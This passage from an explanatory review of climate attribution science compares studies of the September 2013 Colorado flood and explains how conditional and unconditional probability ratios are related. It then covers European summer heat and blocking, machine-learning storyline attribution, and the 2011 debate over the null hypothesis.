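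The most prominent moisture sources were in the Gulf of Mexico. In an average September the same method points to the coastal Pacific, so Trenberth and colleagues' inference would have been reasonable for a more typical storm. However, the method moves each column of air as a unit, so it cannot separate water that arrives from different directions at different heights. *The great Colorado flood of September 2013*, a detailed account by Gochis and colleagues (2015), lists the Gulf of Mexico, the Caribbean and the tropical eastern Pacific as sources.

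The source of the moisture matters because the Gulf and the coastal Pacific have not warmed equally. Eden and colleagues put summer warming at 0.8 times the global average in the Gulf and 1.5 times in the coastal Pacific. If air carries 7% more vapour per degree of local warming, 1 °C of global warming would add about 6% to the water in air from the Gulf and about 10% to the water in air from the Pacific.

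To estimate the change in likelihood, Eden and colleagues collected the wettest single day and the wettest five days of each year, in any season, from 116 weather stations. This gave 7,452 station-years of data. Neighbouring stations record the same storms, however, and the team estimated that the 116 stations were worth about 21 independent ones for one-day rain and 12 for five-day rain. They left out the extremes of 2013 and fitted a GEV distribution whose location and scale depend on global mean temperature T:

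μ′ = μ exp(αT/μ)

σ′ = σ exp(αT/μ)

Here α is the trend in the yearly maxima per degree of global warming. Since μ and σ grow by the same factor, rainfall at every level of rarity grows by the same percentage. Between the climates of 1915 and 2013, the fit gives an increase of 3.8% in extreme one-day rain (range −0.6% to 10.5%) and 4.8% in extreme five-day rain (1.0% to 13.7%). The corresponding PRs for rain as heavy as that of 2013 are 1.4 and 1.9.

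These PRs depend heavily on the shape of the tail. Far into the tail of a GEV distribution, the yearly probability of exceeding an amount x is about [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ). For five-day rain, in millimetres per day, the fit for 2013 has μ = 10.3, σ = 3.8 and ξ = 0.034. The largest five-day total of 2013 was 391 mm, or 78.2 mm per day. In the climate of 1915, that amount was as improbable as 82.0 mm per day, which is 4.8% more, was in 2013. The term in square brackets is 1.608 for 78.2 mm and 1.641 for 82.0 mm, so the PR is about (1.641/1.608)^(1/0.034), or 1.8, close to the published 1.9. But ξ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.071, and over that range the same 4.8% gives a PR between about 1.5 and 2.1.

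Eden and colleagues repeated the analysis with two global climate models, EC-Earth and HadGEM3-A. For HadGEM3-A they also had a second ensemble without human influence, so they could directly compare 2013 with and without that influence. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Data | Comparison | PR, one-day rain | PR, five-day rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 stations | 2013 with 1915 | 1.4 (1.0 to 2.0) | 1.9 (1.1 to 4.1) |
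| EC-Earth, 16 runs | 2013 with 1915 | 0.92 to 1.94 | 0.87 to 1.92 |
| HadGEM3-A, 15 runs | 2013 with 1915 | 0.88 to 2.34 | 0.62 to 2.23 |
| HadGEM3-A, 15 runs of each world | 2013 with and without human influence | No change | 0.72 (0.25 to 1.22) |

The last estimate for five-day rain is also a decline, like the one Hoerling and colleagues had found, but its range easily includes no change. Combining all the methods, Eden and colleagues concluded that extreme one-day rain had become modestly more likely, although the range extends down to no change. They detected no change in five-day rain. For both durations, the combined increase in rainfall amount was smaller than the 6% to 7% they expected from the Clausius–Clapeyron relation. They concluded that an estimate based on thermodynamics alone would have overstated the rise in risk.

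That conclusion depends partly on the models. The station data alone give central estimates below 6%, but their ranges extend past 7%, so they are also compatible with the full Clausius–Clapeyron increase, as Eden and colleagues acknowledge. EC-Earth's grid is slightly coarser than GEOS-5's, and HadGEM3-A's is finer but still much coarser than Trenberth and colleagues had asked for. The combined range also omits uncertainty about the models, which the team had too little data to estimate.

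### Running the storm again in a cooler world

Pall, Patricola and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnosing conditional anthropogenic contributions to heavy Colorado rainfall in September 2013*, simulated the storm itself with and without warming, as Trenberth and colleagues had called for. They doubted that a global model left to produce its own weather would generate the right pattern in an ensemble of practical size, so they used a regional model, which covers only part of the globe and needs atmospheric conditions at its edges as input. This is the pseudo-global warming method from the earlier table, which Wang and colleagues later applied to Harvey.

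The researchers began by simulating the real storm. Their regional model covered the United States in cells 12 km wide and started from the observed state of the atmosphere, land and sea at the start of 7 September, two days before the wet week. Every six hours after that, they used a global reconstruction of the observed weather to update the sea temperature, and the winds, temperature, humidity and pressure at the edges of the region. The model calculated the weather inside the region. They ran it 101 times, adding small random disturbances to sample the uncertainty about the exact state of the atmosphere.

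They then used a global model to estimate what human influence had changed. They compared 50 runs of the world as it is with 50 runs of a world without human emissions, with greenhouse gases at 1855 levels and correspondingly cooler seas. The difference between the two sets of runs in September 2013 was their warming signal. It included changes in temperature at every height and place, as well as changes in humidity, pressure and wind.

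Finally, they subtracted this signal from the observed data used for the regional model's initial and boundary conditions, and lowered the model's greenhouse gases to preindustrial levels. They left aerosols and ozone unchanged because they expected little effect from either. They then simulated the storm another 101 times under these altered conditions. The low and the high appeared in nearly the same places, but the atmosphere was cooler and drier.

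In the simulations with warming, the week's rain over northeast Colorado was on average 30% heavier (plus or minus 9 percentage points). Pall and colleagues estimate that 82 mm actually fell on the area in those seven days. Of the runs with warming, 54% reached that total, compared with 27% of those without, a ratio of 2.0. The ratio varies with the rainfall threshold, but the lower end of its uncertainty range stays above 1.3 for thresholds within about 20% of the observed amount. The team therefore reports that warming made a week at least that wet at least 1.3 times as likely.

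This ratio measures how much warming raised the odds of extreme rain once the weather of that week was in place. It is easy to mistake for an ordinary PR. A week this wet occurred in 54% of the runs, though not in 54% of Colorado's Septembers, because every run started from the weather of 7 September 2013 and received the observed weather at its edges. Pall and colleagues emphasize that they did not estimate how often such weather occurs or whether warming has changed that.

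### Why the rain increased by 30%

The simulated warming over northeast Colorado was 1.3 °C. Air can hold about 7% more water per degree of warming, so basic thermodynamics accounts for an increase of about 9%. But water vapour over the area rose by 15%, because the winds brought in more of it, and rain rose by 30%. About 21 percentage points of the increase in rain therefore need another explanation.

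Pall and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is a feedback within the storm, in which heat from condensing vapour strengthens the updraughts and they draw in more moist air. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues later suggested the same feedback for the Gulf Coast. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Hindcasting Study Investigates the Extreme 2013 Colorado Flood*, Pall says the team had expected the mountains to push water out of the air, but had not realized that the rain would also pull more air in. In the simulations, rain from local updraughts rose by 45% and rain from the broader weather system by only 17%, which fits this explanation.

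The second explanation is a change in circulation. In the warmer simulations, the clockwise flow around high pressure was stronger from Colorado to the Atlantic and carried more moisture north from the Gulf of Mexico and the tropical eastern Pacific. This makes the 30% less certain, because Pall and colleagues held the circulation only approximately fixed. The warming signal they subtracted included wind changes from a global model, and the regional model could also alter the winds inside its borders.

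The paper is not quite consistent about how much the change in circulation contributed. Pall and colleagues attribute the increase in moisture transport largely to this change in their results, but in their conclusions they argue that the large-scale pattern changed so little that the extra rain must come mainly from well-understood warming and the feedbacks it set off in the storm. A third set of runs, with the temperature and humidity changed but the winds at the edges left as observed, would have helped to separate the effects of circulation and warming. Without it, the 9% is secure because it follows from basic physics, but we don't know how much of the rest of the increase would remain if the global model's winds were wrong.

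Pall and colleagues raise another risk of strong conditioning. A record-breaking storm may depend on such a particular arrangement of winds and moisture that almost any change would weaken it. Some of the reduction in rain from removing the warming would then come from disturbing that arrangement rather than from cooler air. They reply that the large-scale pattern barely changed when they removed the warming, but admit that this only partly answers the concern.

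### Where the four analyses disagree

The table sets out what each group asked and found.

| Analysis | Question | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoerling and colleagues | Has heavy September rain become more likely since the late 19th century? | Five-day September rain over northeast Colorado, from any weather pattern | Less likely, by 12% above the 95th percentile and 44% above the 99th, in one model |
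| Trenberth and colleagues | Given the weather pattern, did a warmer sea add moisture? | The flood of September 2013 | Yes, from the Pacific west of Mexico, with no estimate of the extra rain |
| Eden and colleagues | Has rain this heavy become more likely since 1915, or because of human influence? | Wettest day and wettest five days of the year, from any weather pattern | One-day rain modestly more likely, no detectable change for five-day rain |
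| Pall and colleagues | Given nearly the same weather pattern, how much did human influence add to the rain? | Rain over northeast Colorado from 9 to 15 September 2013 | 30% more rain, and at least 1.3 times the conditional probability |

The findings of Eden and Pall seem to conflict the most. Eden's group found that the Clausius–Clapeyron relation overstated the effect of warming, while Pall's group found that it accounted for less than a third of the effect. But Eden's group estimated the change in extreme rain from every kind of weather, and Pall's group estimated the change in one storm. They can both be right if, for example, warming has made the weather patterns that bring heavy rain less frequent but wetter. None of the four groups showed that this has happened in Colorado.

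The two probabilistic studies also covered different times of year. Hoerling and colleagues considered only September, while Eden and colleagues considered the whole year. An increase at the stations in the wettest five days of the year is therefore compatible with a decline in September, especially if many of the year's heaviest rains come in another season.

The two sides disagree about where the same air, in the same week, got its moisture. Eden and colleagues have the better evidence for the Gulf as the main source, because they traced the winds instead of relying on satellite images. Gochis and colleagues suggest that the Pacific contributed as well. The answer affects the details of Trenberth and colleagues' argument more than its substance. Pall and colleagues found about 1 °C of warming over both seas, enough to add roughly 7% to the moisture available from either. If the Gulf was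 the main source, the hot patch of Pacific loses most of its importance, but the storm's moisture still came from a warmer sea.

Whether the global models were adequate is harder to settle. The absence of such a storm from 12 simulated Septembers is weak evidence against them, because a storm with a 1% chance of occurring in any September would be missing from all 12 runs 89% of the time. The more important question is whether a model with 100 km cells can correctly simulate how heavy rain responds to warming. Hoerling and colleagues showed that their model's rainfall statistics were realistic, but a model can match the statistics of the present climate and still be wrong about how rainfall will change. If the feedback that Pall and colleagues describe is real, it operates in updraughts much smaller than a 100 km cell, and a global model can represent it only crudely. On the other hand, the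 regional model could not have revealed a decline in the frequency of such weather, because its users supplied the weather as an input.

Later work directly contradicts one claim in NOAA's press release, that climate change had not made the flooding of September 2013 more intense. Hoerling and colleagues had no evidence about the intensity of that storm, and the only group that simulated it with and without warming found that warming had made it considerably wetter.

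## European summers and blocking: how the two answers are related

The conflicting results for the Colorado floods could both be right if warming has made the weather patterns that bring heavy rain rarer but wetter. Checking this requires knowing how a conditional probability ratio is related to an unconditional one. In *Reconciling Risk-Based and Storyline Attribution with Bayes Theorem*, Buschow, Friederichs and Hense (2024) derive a short equation that connects the two ratios and apply it to summers in central Europe, where temperature depends strongly on blocking highs.

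### The identity

Write E for an event, such as heavy rain, and C for a condition, such as a particular weather pattern. In either world, the probability of the event given the condition is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of the condition:

P(E|C) = P(E,C) / P(C)

The conditional probability ratio is this quantity in the factual world (subscript 1) divided by the same quantity in the counterfactual world (subscript 0):

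PR(E|C) = [P₁(E,C) / P₁(C)] / [P₀(E,C) / P₀(C)]

Rearranging the four terms gives the identity:

PR(E|C) = PR(E,C) / PR(C)

The factor by which warming has changed the probability of rain given the pattern equals the factor for rain and pattern together divided by the factor for the pattern alone. The last two factors are unconditional, so a conditional result can be calculated from two probabilistic ones. *On the role of moderator and mediator variables in conditional event attribution*, a follow-up by Buschow, Friederichs and Hense (2026), gives this derivation. It is shorter than their original one, which uses Bayes' theorem.

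### From one pattern to all heavy rain

Suppose heavy rain has become 1.3 times as likely given a certain pattern, as in the lower estimate for Colorado, and the pattern has become 0.7 times as likely. The 0.7 is invented, since nobody has measured it for Colorado. The identity then gives PR(E,C) = 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. Heavy rain from this pattern would be 9% less likely overall, even though the pattern is more likely to bring heavy rain when it occurs.

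The 0.91 applies to only one pattern. Other patterns bring heavy rain too, so finding the change in the overall probability of heavy rain requires a sum over all patterns. The table adds more invented numbers to show how the total can rise while one pattern's contribution falls.

| Yearly probability | Without warming | With warming | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern occurs | 10% | 7% | 0.70 |
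| Heavy rain, given the pattern | 20% | 26% | 1.30 |
| Heavy rain with the pattern | 2.00% | 1.82% | 0.91 |
| Heavy rain without the pattern | 0.90% | 1.21% | 1.34 |
| Heavy rain in total | 2.90% | 3.03% | 1.04 |

Shepherd splits the total probability in the same way, into rain with the pattern and rain without it. He recommends assuming that the pattern's frequency has not changed unless there is strong reason to think it has, because estimates of that change are very uncertain. He also expects the change in frequency to matter little compared with the change in rain given the pattern. In the invented example, however, the pattern becomes 30% less frequent while rain given the pattern increases by 30%. Ignoring the change in frequency would make a 9% decrease in rain from this pattern look like a 30% increase.

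There is a way to reach the total without adding up the other patterns. Yiou, Jézéquel and colleagues (2017), in *A statistical framework for conditional extreme event attribution*, use a third ratio, for the probability that the pattern was present given that heavy rain fell:

PR(E) = PR(E|C) × PR(C) / PR(C|E)

In the example, the pattern accounts for 69% of heavy rains without warming and 60% with it, a ratio of 0.871, and 0.91 / 0.871 is again 1.04. (Yiou and colleagues define the overall ratio as p₀/p₁, the inverse of the PR, so in their paper an overall ratio below 1 means that the event has become more likely.)

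The third ratio is hard to estimate from real data. Noyelle, Faranda and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing the occurrence and intensity of extreme events*, point out that records of limited length contain too few patterns like that of an extreme event. The frequency of the pattern is hard to estimate for the same reason. A researcher with a good conditional ratio may therefore be unable to convert it into an unconditional one, even though the equation is exact.

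### A model with two normal variables

Buschow and colleagues use a simple model to show how much conditioning can change a result. It has an event variable and a condition variable, which one can think of as summer temperature and blocking. Both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. Without warming both means are zero. Warming raises the mean of the event variable by a and the mean of the condition variable by b. For an event value x and a condition value c, the conditional ratio is then

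ln PR(x|c) = [(a − ρb) / (1 − ρ²)] × [x − a/2 − ρ(c − b/2)]

The numerator a − ρb is the part of the warming shift that remains once the condition is fixed, and 1 − ρ² is the remaining variance. The last bracket measures how far the event lies above the midpoint of the two worlds' expected values given the condition. Setting ρ to zero gives the unconditional ratio.

With a warming shift of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and an event value of 3, the unconditional ratio is e^2.5, or 12.2. If warming does not change the condition (b = 0) and the condition has a value of 1.5, the conditional ratio is e^(1.3/0.36), or 37. The table also gives two more cases and the ratios for reaching or exceeding 3.

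| Condition | Expected value without and with warming | Ratio for exactly 3 | Ratio for 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 1 | 12.2 | 17 |
| 1.5, unaffected by warming | 1.2 and 2.2 | 37 | 68 |
| 3, unaffected by warming | 2.4 and 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 1.5, with its mean raised by 1 | 1.2 and 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Fixing the condition removes random variation, reducing the standard deviation of the event variable from 1 to 0.6. The curves for the two worlds then overlap less, so an observation distinguishes them more clearly, and the ratio rises from 12.2 to 37. Fixing the condition also changes what counts as unusual. With a condition value of 3, we would expect a very hot summer in either world, and a temperature of 3 lies almost midway between the two expected values. The ratio falls to 1.3, even though warming still adds a full unit to the expected temperature. A ratio near 1 therefore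 doesn't show that warming left the size of the event unchanged.

### Exact values and thresholds

The figures of 12.2, 37, 1.3 and 2.6 are for a value of exactly 3. A continuous variable has zero probability of taking any exact value, so these figures are ratios of probability densities, which are the heights of the two curves at that point. Most probabilistic studies report ratios for exceeding a threshold, as in the last column. Buschow and colleagues use exact values because a threshold for the condition would cover all summers with at least as much blocking as the one observed, including some with far more.

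The two kinds of ratio can fall on opposite sides of 1. If warming shifts a curve upwards without changing its shape, exceeding any threshold becomes more likely, but a moderately high value can become less likely because some of the summers that would have had that value are now hotter. Buschow and colleagues show that the two ratios converge far out in the tail for GEV distributions without an upper limit, if warming changes only the location. In the normal example, they still differ by a factor of more than three when the condition is 3.

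A threshold ratio also depends on the threshold, as in the worked example for Russia. Hagan (2026), in *Attributing extreme-event probability to a source variable*, calculated ratios at a range of thresholds for two heat waves, using one site for each. As the threshold rose, the ratio increased from near 1 to about 2 for the 2003 European heat wave, and to about 10 for the 2010 Russian one, where he had to extrapolate his fitted model. He concludes that a ratio quoted without its threshold is underspecified.

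### Moderators and mediators

In the last row of the normal model's table, warming affects the condition as well as the event, and the ratio drops from 37 to 2.6. Buschow and colleagues (2024) call a condition a moderator if warming doesn't affect it, and a mediator if warming acts on the event through it. Blocking is close to a moderator if its frequency has no trend.

Their example of a mediator is the previous month's temperature. Suppose someone wants to know how warming affected August 2010 in eastern Europe, given the hot July before it. July was hot partly because of warming, and a hot July tends to lead to a hot August. Fixing July's temperature therefore removes the part of warming's effect on August that came through July.

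In the table, a July value of 1.5 is 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the world without warming but only 0.5 above normal in the warmer world. The same July temperature therefore requires a larger natural fluctuation in the cooler world, and because the correlation between the months is 0.8, a larger anomaly is expected to carry over into August. The expected August value is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 in the cooler world and 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 in the warmer one, so only 0.2 of the original shift of 1 is left. The conditional result is correct, but it measures what warming added to August beyond what July's temperature already implied.

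Buschow and colleagues changed the terms in the 2026 paper. They call a condition that warming does not affect a "pure covariate", and use "moderator" only for a variable that changes the strength of warming's effect. The time of year is a moderator in this newer sense if a region warms more in some seasons than in others. Holding the time of year fixed gives the effect for one season, which may be larger or smaller than the average.

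A correlation cannot show whether a condition is a mediator. July and August might both be hot because of a third factor, such as a warm sea, and the formula would still remove part of the warming signal. Researchers could test whether July is a mediator by setting its temperature in a climate model and seeing whether August's changed. Storyline simulations are experiments of this kind, because they impose the weather pattern instead of selecting cases in which it occurred. Judea Pearl, one of Hannart's co-authors, writes the probability from such an experiment as P(E|do(C)) to distinguish it from P(E|C).

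The identity holds for observed conditions, but it holds for imposed ones only if imposing the condition gives the same probabilities as observing it. This may not be true when the condition and the event share causes. Pall and colleagues imposed the large-scale weather, which is another reason to be cautious about multiplying the Colorado figure of 1.3 by a change in the pattern's frequency.

### Central European summers from 1990 to 2014

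For a real case, Buschow and colleagues used the average temperature of central Europe from June to August. Their observations came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a forecast model. Their blocking index was how often each location was under a block or a ridge of high pressure extending north from the subtropics, averaged over the region and the summer. A weather system counted only if it covered at least 500,000 km² and lasted at least four days. The index relies on differences in pressure patterns across the map and on short-term anomalies, so that the expansion of warmer air isn't counted as extra blocking.

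Eight climate models simulated the two worlds, with 114 runs of the historical climate and 76 runs without human influence. The team estimated natural variability from another 3,912 simulated years of preindustrial climate. For each year, they drew a two-dimensional bell curve around the temperature and blocking in every run. They then averaged the curves for each world, weighting the models equally. To get the joint ratio, they divided the height of the historical curve at the observed temperature and blocking by the height of the other curve at the same point. They divided the joint ratio by the ratio for blocking alone to get the conditional ratio, as in the identity. They repeated the calculation 800 times with different samples of models and estimates of variability.

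The results follow the pattern of the simple model. The team uses a conventional scale on which a ratio above 3 is "substantial" evidence for the warmer world and one above 12 is "strong", regardless of prior belief. Without conditioning on blocking, only the summers of 2003, 2007 and 2010 reached 3, and only 2010 was strong. With conditioning, more than half of the summers after 1990 reached 3, the first in 1992. The summer of 2014 was just over 1 °C warmer than the 1961–1990 average and hardly stood out by temperature alone. But it had very little blocking, and that much warmth with so little blocking would have been highly unlikely in the cooler world.

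The summer of 2006 went the other way. Blocking was exceptionally strong and explained much of the heat, so conditioning lowered the ratio.

These results depend on how well the models simulate blocking, which they simulate less well than temperature. Many runs had significantly more blocking than ERA5. This could inflate the conditional ratios, because a model with too much blocking makes a warm summer with little blocking seem even more unusual. When the team repeated the analysis without the four most biased models, the ratios fell only slightly. They found no significant trend in observed blocking, and blocking differed little between the two simulated worlds, so conditioning on it probably removed little of the warming signal.

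### The summers of 2006 and 2007

In their follow-up, Buschow and colleagues compared the summers of 2006 and 2007, which were both about 1.5 °C warmer than the 1961–1990 average despite very different weather. In 2006 there were ten more days of blocking than average, after a wet spring with only slightly warm seas. In 2007 blocking was near average, but the spring had been dry and the seas around Europe exceptionally warm. The team used seven climate models and conditioned on blocking, spring rainfall and spring sea temperature.

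The ratio was about 10 for both summers without conditions, but about 1 for 2006 and about 100 for 2007 with all three conditions fixed. Blocking had the largest effect and explained around half of the natural variation in summer temperature, while spring rainfall made hardly any difference. Sea temperature acted like a mediator in the statistics. The seas had warmed strongly, so fixing their temperature removed part of the signal. The team stresses that its analysis cannot show whether warm seas in spring cause hot summers.

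Once they control for these conditions, Buschow and colleagues find no evidence that warming made the summer of 2006 more likely. This conclusion applies only to the exact temperature observed. Under the same blocking, the expected temperature was still higher in the warmer world, as it was in the simple model when the ratio fell to 1.3. Warming may therefore still have made that summer hotter.

The team's two studies also disagree about 2006 before any conditioning, with a ratio below 3 in the first and about 10 in the second. A likely reason is that the first study allowed for more random variation. It drew wide curves around individual runs that already differed by chance, while the second drew one curve around the average of the models. The contrast between 2006 and 2007 is more trustworthy than the exact ratios. Both studies also assume that temperature and blocking are related in the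 same way in both worlds, so neither could have detected whether warming made blocked summers heat up more than others.

### Putting probabilities on storylines with machine learning

A blocking index reduces a summer's circulation to one number, while storyline studies usually fix the weather pattern in much more detail. Researchers can look for similar patterns in past weather, as Noyelle and colleagues did for a heat wave in 2019, a windstorm in 2020 and heavy rain in 2021. For each event, they used the 72 most similar days between 1950 and 2021 to estimate a conditional probability ratio. They found more statistically significant changes than with an unconditional GEV analysis, and interpreted this as evidence of a stronger climate signal. But the normal model shows that conditioning can also increase significance by removing noise, even if the effect of warming is no larger. The method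 is also harder to apply to exceptional patterns, because they have few good matches.

Loer, Schillinger and Sippel (2026), in *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*, train a neural network to estimate the range of temperatures that a given circulation pattern could produce at different levels of global warming. The network is a distributional autoencoder, which compresses temperature maps into a short code and generates a range of possible maps from that code. They train it on 90 runs of one climate model, CESM2. A second part of the network predicts the code from the circulation over the North Atlantic and Europe and the level of global warming. The network also uses random numbers, so the same circulation gives a slightly different map each time. This variation represents other influences on temperature, such as dry soil.

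During training, the network produces two maps, A and B, for each true map T, and the team adjusts it to minimize the average of

½(‖T − A‖ + ‖T − B‖) − ½‖A − B‖

where the double bars denote the distance between two maps. The first term penalizes maps that are far from the truth. The second rewards differences between the two predictions, which keeps the network from producing the same map every time. The score is best on average when the predictions vary as much as the real temperatures do under the same circulation.

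To attribute an event, the team enters the event's circulation and generates 100 maps at the actual level of warming and another 100 with warming set to zero. The difference between the two sets' medians gives the change in intensity. Dividing the share of maps above a threshold in the first set by the share in the second gives the conditional probability ratio.

The team tested the method on runs that the network had not seen in training. In three ordinary CESM2 runs, the median error across locations was 0.84 °C. A harder test used three simulations of a preindustrial climate in which the modellers had pushed the winds towards those of the ordinary runs, to show what the same circulation would do without warming. The error there was 0.91 °C. The predicted ranges were also well calibrated. For example, temperatures fell below the predicted 90% level about 90% of the time. The test was not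 completely independent, because the team also looked at errors on these runs when choosing the network's settings.

The study also compared the neural network with quantile regression, a simpler method that estimates each percentile of the temperature distribution directly. For a region centred on France, the network had smaller errors in both the factual and counterfactual tests, with similar calibration. Its main advantage is that one network produces complete maps, while quantile regression needs a separate model for each percentile and region.

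Loer and colleagues then applied the network to the European heat wave of 2003, using the observed circulation around 11 August. They estimate that, given this circulation, warming made the five-day heat over the same French region 1.3 °C more intense and 5.7 times as likely. If the same circulation returned in 2053, the heat would be 2.7 °C more intense than in 2003 and 3.2 times as likely.

The ratio for 2053 is smaller than the one for 2003, despite the larger added warming, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the threshold is 3.2 times as likely to be passed in 2053 as in 2003, the probability of passing it was at most about 31% in 2003 and would have been at most about 5% without warming. At most about five of the 100 counterfactual maps therefore pass the threshold, so the 2003 ratio of 5.7 is very uncertain. When the team resampled the maps to estimate this uncertainty, some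 samples contained no counterfactual event.

The estimate also relies on what the network learned from a single climate model, and the real circulation of 2003 may differ from anything that model produces. The network overestimated the heat in Italy and on the North African coast, for example. Training on several models and adjusting the network to real observations could reduce such errors.

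## The argument over false negatives and false positives

When Buschow and colleagues accounted for blocking, they found substantial evidence of warming in many more summers. Supporters of the storyline approach have long argued that the usual methods miss real influences. Their critics worry more about claiming influences that do not exist. The argument began in 2011 over what scientists should assume before they look at the evidence, and only later became about storylines.

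### Three essays on the null hypothesis

A null hypothesis is the assumption researchers keep unless the data are hard to reconcile with it. In attribution studies, the null hypothesis is usually that human activity had no effect. By convention, researchers reject it only if data at least as extreme as theirs would occur less than 5% of the time without any effect. This rule limits false positives to 5% of the cases in which there is no effect, but it doesn't limit false negatives.

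In early 2011 Kevin Trenberth told a meeting of the American Meteorological Society that scientists should reverse the null hypothesis, so that the burden of proof would fall on anyone claiming that humans had no influence. Mike Hulme, editor of the journal *WIREs Climate Change*, then invited him and Judith Curry, a climate scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, to write essays for and against the idea, as Curry (2011) recounts in *Null hypothesis discussion thread*. Myles Allen, whose 2003 commentary had started the probabilistic approach, replied to both.

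Trenberth (2011), in *Attribution of climate variations and trends to human influences and natural variability*, argues that "no human influence" was an appropriate null hypothesis until 2007. That year, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, called global warming "unequivocal" and very likely due to human activities. He argues that scientists who still start every new study from that null hypothesis ignore what is already known, and he thinks this has led to too many false negatives.

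He illustrates the problem with a bell curve of temperatures that warming has shifted by one standard deviation, a large change. Under the 5% rule, a temperature counts as significant only if it lies at least 1.96 standard deviations from the old mean. Only 17% of temperatures in the warmer climate are that far from it, so a test of a single value would miss the change 83% of the time.

Trenberth also objects that when climate models cannot reproduce an event, researchers often conclude that natural variability caused it. He thinks they should conclude instead that their tools are inadequate. He acknowledges that models can also mislead in the other direction, because if they underestimate natural variability, a human influence may seem to stand out from it when it does not.

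Trenberth admits a difficulty with reversing the null hypothesis. "No change" is precise but "some change" is not, so researchers would have to test a specific change, such as a 5% increase in precipitation. Precipitation varies so much that the data often couldn't rule out either a 5% increase or no increase, and the conclusion would then depend on which one the researchers had chosen as the null. Trenberth also writes that models simulate the chain of causes behind the record floods of 2010 too poorly to disprove a human role. With a reversed null hypothesis, poor models would make the claim of human influence hard to reject, just as they now make it hard to reject the claim of no influence.

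Allen (2011, *In defense of the traditional null hypothesis*) calls the proposal misguided. Human influence has made some weather events more likely and others less likely, and he thinks it is important to find out which. His null hypothesis, unlike the one Trenberth attacks, is that human influence has not increased the probability of the event. It is hard to believe that warming has had exactly zero effect on any storm, since every storm now forms in warmer and moister air. But it is quite possible that warming has not made a particular kind of storm more frequent, and a general belief in global warming doesn't settle whether it has.

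Curry (2011), in *Nullifying the climate null hypothesis*, criticizes Trenberth for a different reason: she thinks null hypotheses are unsuited to attribution, whichever way round they are. In a blog post about the exchange, Curry (2011) discusses the IPCC's statement that most of the warming since the mid-20th century is due to greenhouse gases. Almost everyone accepts that humans have some influence on climate, she argues, so refuting "no influence" does not support "most". The logical null hypothesis would be "less than half", but then the difference between 49% and 51% seems to matter a great deal. She would rather scientists debated how large the human contribution is compared with natural variability. She also warns that reversing the burden of proof might redirect research and funding towards attempts to disprove dangerous climate change.

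Allen describes Curry's position as abandoning hypothesis tests, which he considers even worse than Trenberth's proposal. Curry replies that she made no such general recommendation and was writing only about attribution. She quotes a passage in which Allen defends the word "most" as a useful threshold, large enough to matter for policy and small enough that scientists can reject "not most" with reasonable confidence.

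Trenberth and Curry disagree about how much humans have changed the climate, but both write that scientists should ask how large the human component is, rather than whether it exists. An estimate with a range answers that question without a null hypothesis, and it also shows whether a study could have detected an effect worth knowing about. Two studies might both report "no significant change", one with a range of −1% to 2% and the other with a range of −20% to 40%, but only the first rules out a large change.

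### A hundred events and a weak test

How often a finding of "no effect" is wrong depends on the test and on how many of the events were affected. Suppose researchers study 100 extreme events, and warming has made 80 of them more likely. Their test has a false positive rate of 5% and a power (the probability of detecting a real effect) of 20%, slightly higher than the 17% in Trenberth's illustration.

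The researchers correctly flag 16 of the 80 affected events and wrongly flag one of the 20 unaffected events, so 16 of their 17 flags are right. They report "no effect found" for the other 83 events. Of those, 64 were affected, so readers who take "no effect found" to mean "no effect" will be wrong about 77% of them.

The table shows how the result changes with the number of affected events, for the same test.

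| Events truly affected | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Flags that are wrong | "No effect found" but affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 1 | 64 | 6% | 77% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5 | 40 | 20% | 46% |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 50% | 17% |

The first row supports Trenberth's complaint, and the last supports Allen's caution. If warming has affected only a fifth of the events, half of the positive findings are false, even though the test's false positive rate is still 5%.

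Now suppose the researchers reverse the null hypothesis, assuming that every event is affected unless they can show otherwise, and that the reversed test has the same error rate and power. If 80 events are affected, they wrongly find four of them unaffected and correctly find four of the other 20 unaffected. They presume that the remaining 92 are affected, but 16 of those are not, so they make 20 mistakes instead of 65. If only 20 events are affected, reversing the null hypothesis raises the number of mistakes from 20 to 65. The reversal adds no information about any event, and whether it reduces mistakes depends on whether most events are affected, which the researchers are trying to find out.

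A more powerful test does add information. If the researchers could raise the power to 80%, perhaps with longer records or better models, they would miss 16 of the 80 affected events instead of 64. But 16 of their 35 "no effect found" verdicts (46%) would still be wrong, because so few of the events were unaffected.

A method with low power misses most real effects and can also exaggerate the ones it finds. In Trenberth's illustration, warming shifts the temperature curve by one standard deviation, but the temperatures that pass the significance threshold average about 2.5 standard deviations above the old mean. Estimating the shift from those temperatures alone would put it at about two and a half times its true size.

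García-Portela and Maraun, in *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change?*, distinguish overstatements from false positives. Researchers can exaggerate a real effect, and they can exaggerate without testing a null hypothesis. Participants in the dispute often treat overstatements and false positives as the same mistake.

### Starting from what is already known

Trenberth suggested Bayesian statistics as another way of expressing his proposal. In this approach, researchers begin with a prior, the probability they give a hypothesis before seeing the new data, and update it in proportion to how well the hypothesis predicts those data. The blog post *null hypothesis in climate science* (2011) argues that he was trying to describe a Bayesian approach but didn't state it coherently. Its own objection to the conventional tests is that they give the probability of the data if warming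 had no effect, while most people want the probability that warming had an effect, given the data.

In the example of 100 events, the probability that a given event was affected is 80% before the test, or odds of 4 to 1. A positive result is four times as likely for an affected event (20%) as for an unaffected one (5%), so it raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. Because the test is weak, a negative result is almost as likely for an affected event (80%) as for an unaffected one (95%), so it lowers the odds only to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%.

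A conventional report of "no effect found" hides how little the researchers have learned. But the Bayesian answer also depends on the prior. If the prior probability of an effect is 20%, the same negative result lowers it to 17%.

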